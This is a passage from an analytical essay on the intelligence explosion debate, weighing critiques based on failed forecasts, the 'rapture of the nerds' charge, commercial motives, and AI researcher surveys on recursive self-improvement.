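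In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. He reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and security are much better.

Slower progress would give people more chances to find mistakes and change course, provided they used the time. Refuting the intelligence explosion therefore gives us a reason to expect more time, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

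## Failed dates, motives and the charge of religion

Some critics criticize the people who believe in an intelligence explosion rather than the argument for it. They point out that believers keep predicting dates, that the idea sounds like a religion, and that AI companies profit when people take it seriously. Each complaint has some truth, but a bad forecast or a bad motive doesn't make the argument false.

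### When a date passes

Good's argument is about what would follow if people built a machine better than themselves at designing machines, not about when they would build one. In his 1965 paper, which Vinge quotes, Good also forecast that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so the forecast was wrong, but that didn't test his argument about what would happen after one was built.

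Suppose an engineer warns that a town will flood if the dam above it breaks, and adds that the dam will probably break this year. If the dam is still standing in January, the engineer was wrong about its strength, but the town would still flood if it broke.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge (2010) kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity*, and 2030 has not yet passed.

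Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached that date. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations a second in the early 2030s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year at that price, each year's new computers would perform about 10²⁶ computations a second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy that much, so a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, the point he counts as the singularity.

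AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion. If a thousand were enough, steady growth between his two figures would bring the date forward by most of a decade. He also never shows that the software would be ready by then. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he says that a billionfold increase in the intelligence of our civilisation is "such a profound transformation that we call it a singularity". Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that his 2024 sequel keeps the date, and quotes him telling *The Guardian* that we will increase intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He may have meant different quantities, but the date seems firmer than the reasoning behind it. If 2045 passes without a singularity, his hardware curve or his threshold will have been wrong, but Good's argument doesn't depend on either.

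Forecasters who keep missing their dates deserve less trust, and each decade without human-level AI is a little evidence that it is hard to build. Critics can also fairly object when someone answers every failed prediction with a later date, because nothing could then prove that person wrong. Even Chalmers's forecast of "within centuries" cannot be proved wrong this century.

A claim without a date can still be tested if it specifies what should happen once some condition holds. If AI took over the research and progress on the same chips then slowed, that would count against Good's argument in any year. Vinge even gave a date for his sign of failure, a levelling-off in hardware progress. He expected it in the early 2000s if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

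### Ninety-five predictions

The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, jokes that superhuman AI is like fusion power, always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, had tested a similar idea using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

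Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if a forecaster gave one with a 50 per cent chance, and the median answer for a group of experts. He left dates unchanged when people had predicted only a partial AI or only a superintelligence. He also had to make judgement calls, such as whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date.

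The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Only 19 would have if the dates had been spread evenly over the next fifty years. The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. The study concluded that anyone giving a date for AI should be far less certain of it. That is a reasonable conclusion about when human-level AI will arrive, but the study didn't examine what would happen afterwards.

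Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Good and Kurzweil, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

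| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions now look quite different, though some groups made very few. Researchers working on general AI expected it soonest. They may have known more than the others, or people who expect general AI soon may be more likely to work on it.

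Surveys by AI Impacts test Quiggin's joke more directly. Since 2016, the organization has asked large numbers of AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers saw an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest survey, from December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18, unlike the wait for fusion power in the joke, which is always 20 years.

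The 2042 forecast is still doubtful. Its eighteen-year horizon falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspiciously popular. When the latest survey asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions differ in wording and definition, but it is hard to see why that should add 56 years.

### "The rapture of the nerds"

In some Christian beliefs, the rapture is when God lifts believers up to heaven. Critics who call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds" mean that it offers computer enthusiasts the same hope. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, separates two ideas that this phrase combines. In one, people merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing, which does sound like salvation. In the other, machines surpass people and may destroy them. Good's argument is about the second idea, and many who accept it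 fear the result.

Vinge replied in 2010 that people can find religious analogies everywhere. One of his possible routes to a singularity was a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. If that resembled any religion, he said, it would be animism rather than a belief in the apocalypse.

If believers hope that AI will save them from death, as the charge of religion holds, they should expect it to arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly, who wrote the essay about squirrels and intelligence, proposed this as the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007. He had heard that Pattie Maes of MIT once collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that each forecaster expected it when they would be about seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

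According to the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that AI will arrive shortly before they would die. Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of them (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts compared forecasters' ages with how many years away they thought AI was. If the law held, older forecasters would predict a much shorter wait because they have less time left, but the correlation was practically zero (−0.017). AI Impacts says the law may still hold for mind uploading, which could save a person's life more directly. For human-level AI, these results are evidence that fear of death doesn't determine the predicted dates, though forecasters could be wishful in other ways.

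Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the charge more carefully. They argued that belief in the singularity is "fideistic", meaning that people hold it on faith, without enough support from rational argument or observed evidence. They didn't conclude that the singularity won't happen.

The resemblance between the singularity and religious prophecy does not show that the singularity is false. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day. That prediction also resembles the end of the world in the Book of Revelation, but refuting it would require physics.

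Bringsjord and his co-authors are right that believers have often claimed more than they could support, as Good did when he wrote "unquestionably". Thorstad also has good reason to put the burden of proof on defenders. But the charge of religion is much weaker against someone who gives an explosion a 30 per cent chance and can name the measurements that would change that figure, because that person may be wrong but isn't relying on faith.

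### Who profits from belief and who profits from doubt

AI companies need a lot of money from investors, who will pay more for a technology they expect to surpass humans soon. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The article contrasts forecasts like this with slower ones from experts in a recent study. Company leaders' financial interest in early dates is a good reason to discount their forecasts unless they show their evidence.

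Hype doesn't easily explain everything these leaders say. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. A cynic can reply that calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. But if commercial interest can explain both the boasts and the warnings, pointing to it doesn't show whether either is true.

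SMARTmania's article describes filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of the largest AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Former employees have less reason to promote the companies, and some of them are as worried as current ones. But Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the films, found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

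Companies can profit from doubt too. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) points out that regulation could cost AI developers money, and that tobacco companies spent years assuring people that cigarettes were safe. He borrows a distinction from the catastrophic risk researcher Seth Baum between intellectual scepticism, which aims at the truth, and politicised scepticism, which serves some other purpose. Baum warned in 2018 that companies could use doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as other industries had done with doubt about tobacco and global warming, though he thought most of the scepticism at the time was honest.

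Baum also suggests that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. He may be right about some of them, but his suggestion has the same weakness as the claim that believers are afraid of death. Sceptics could have that motive and still be correct about diminishing returns.

Yampolskiy goes too far when he compares scepticism about AI risk with denial of climate change. Scientists have measured global warming, whereas he concedes that nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

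### What AI researchers say when asked

Critics sometimes claim that no serious researcher accepts the argument. That was closer to the truth in 2009 than it is now. That year, a panel convened by the AAAI, the field's main professional association, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) lists among its authors Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Signing the paper doesn't commit them to expecting an explosion, but it shows that leading researchers think the possibility deserves study.

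In its surveys, AI Impacts has asked researchers how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers from 2016. Twelve per cent of researchers thought the argument quite likely to be correct (a chance above 80 per cent), and 17 per cent thought it likely. About 21 per cent gave it roughly even odds, 24 per cent thought it unlikely and 26 per cent thought it quite unlikely. In total, 29 per cent leaned towards the argument and 50 per cent against it.

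*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports that the median answer was "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This makes opinion in 2016 sound more favourable than it was, because half the researchers chose an answer below that range. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, but only 299 answered this question.

The argument is also easier to accept because it is worded in terms of what the loop "could" do, and someone might agree with that while doubting that it will happen. Researchers were more cautious about a concrete outcome. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Based on these answers, a slow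 route to superintelligence looks more likely than not, and a fast one looks unlikely but plausible.

People who find the subject interesting may be more willing to reply. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the responses. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. If researchers who leaned towards the argument had been twice as likely as everyone else to reply in 2016, their true share would have been about 17 per cent instead of 29, still too large to call a fringe.

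More recent evidence comes from smaller groups. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, and describes the field as divided. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26 per cent said AI could already help create better versions of itself that continue the process with little human involvement. Another 21 per cent expected this within two years, and only 3 per cent said it would never happen. The poll asked about recursive self-improvement, not an intelligence explosion.

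The claim that no serious researcher accepts the argument is therefore false, but defenders can't say that the field agrees with them either. Even a large majority on one side wouldn't settle the question, because publishing papers on machine learning doesn't make someone an expert on how quickly returns to research diminish.
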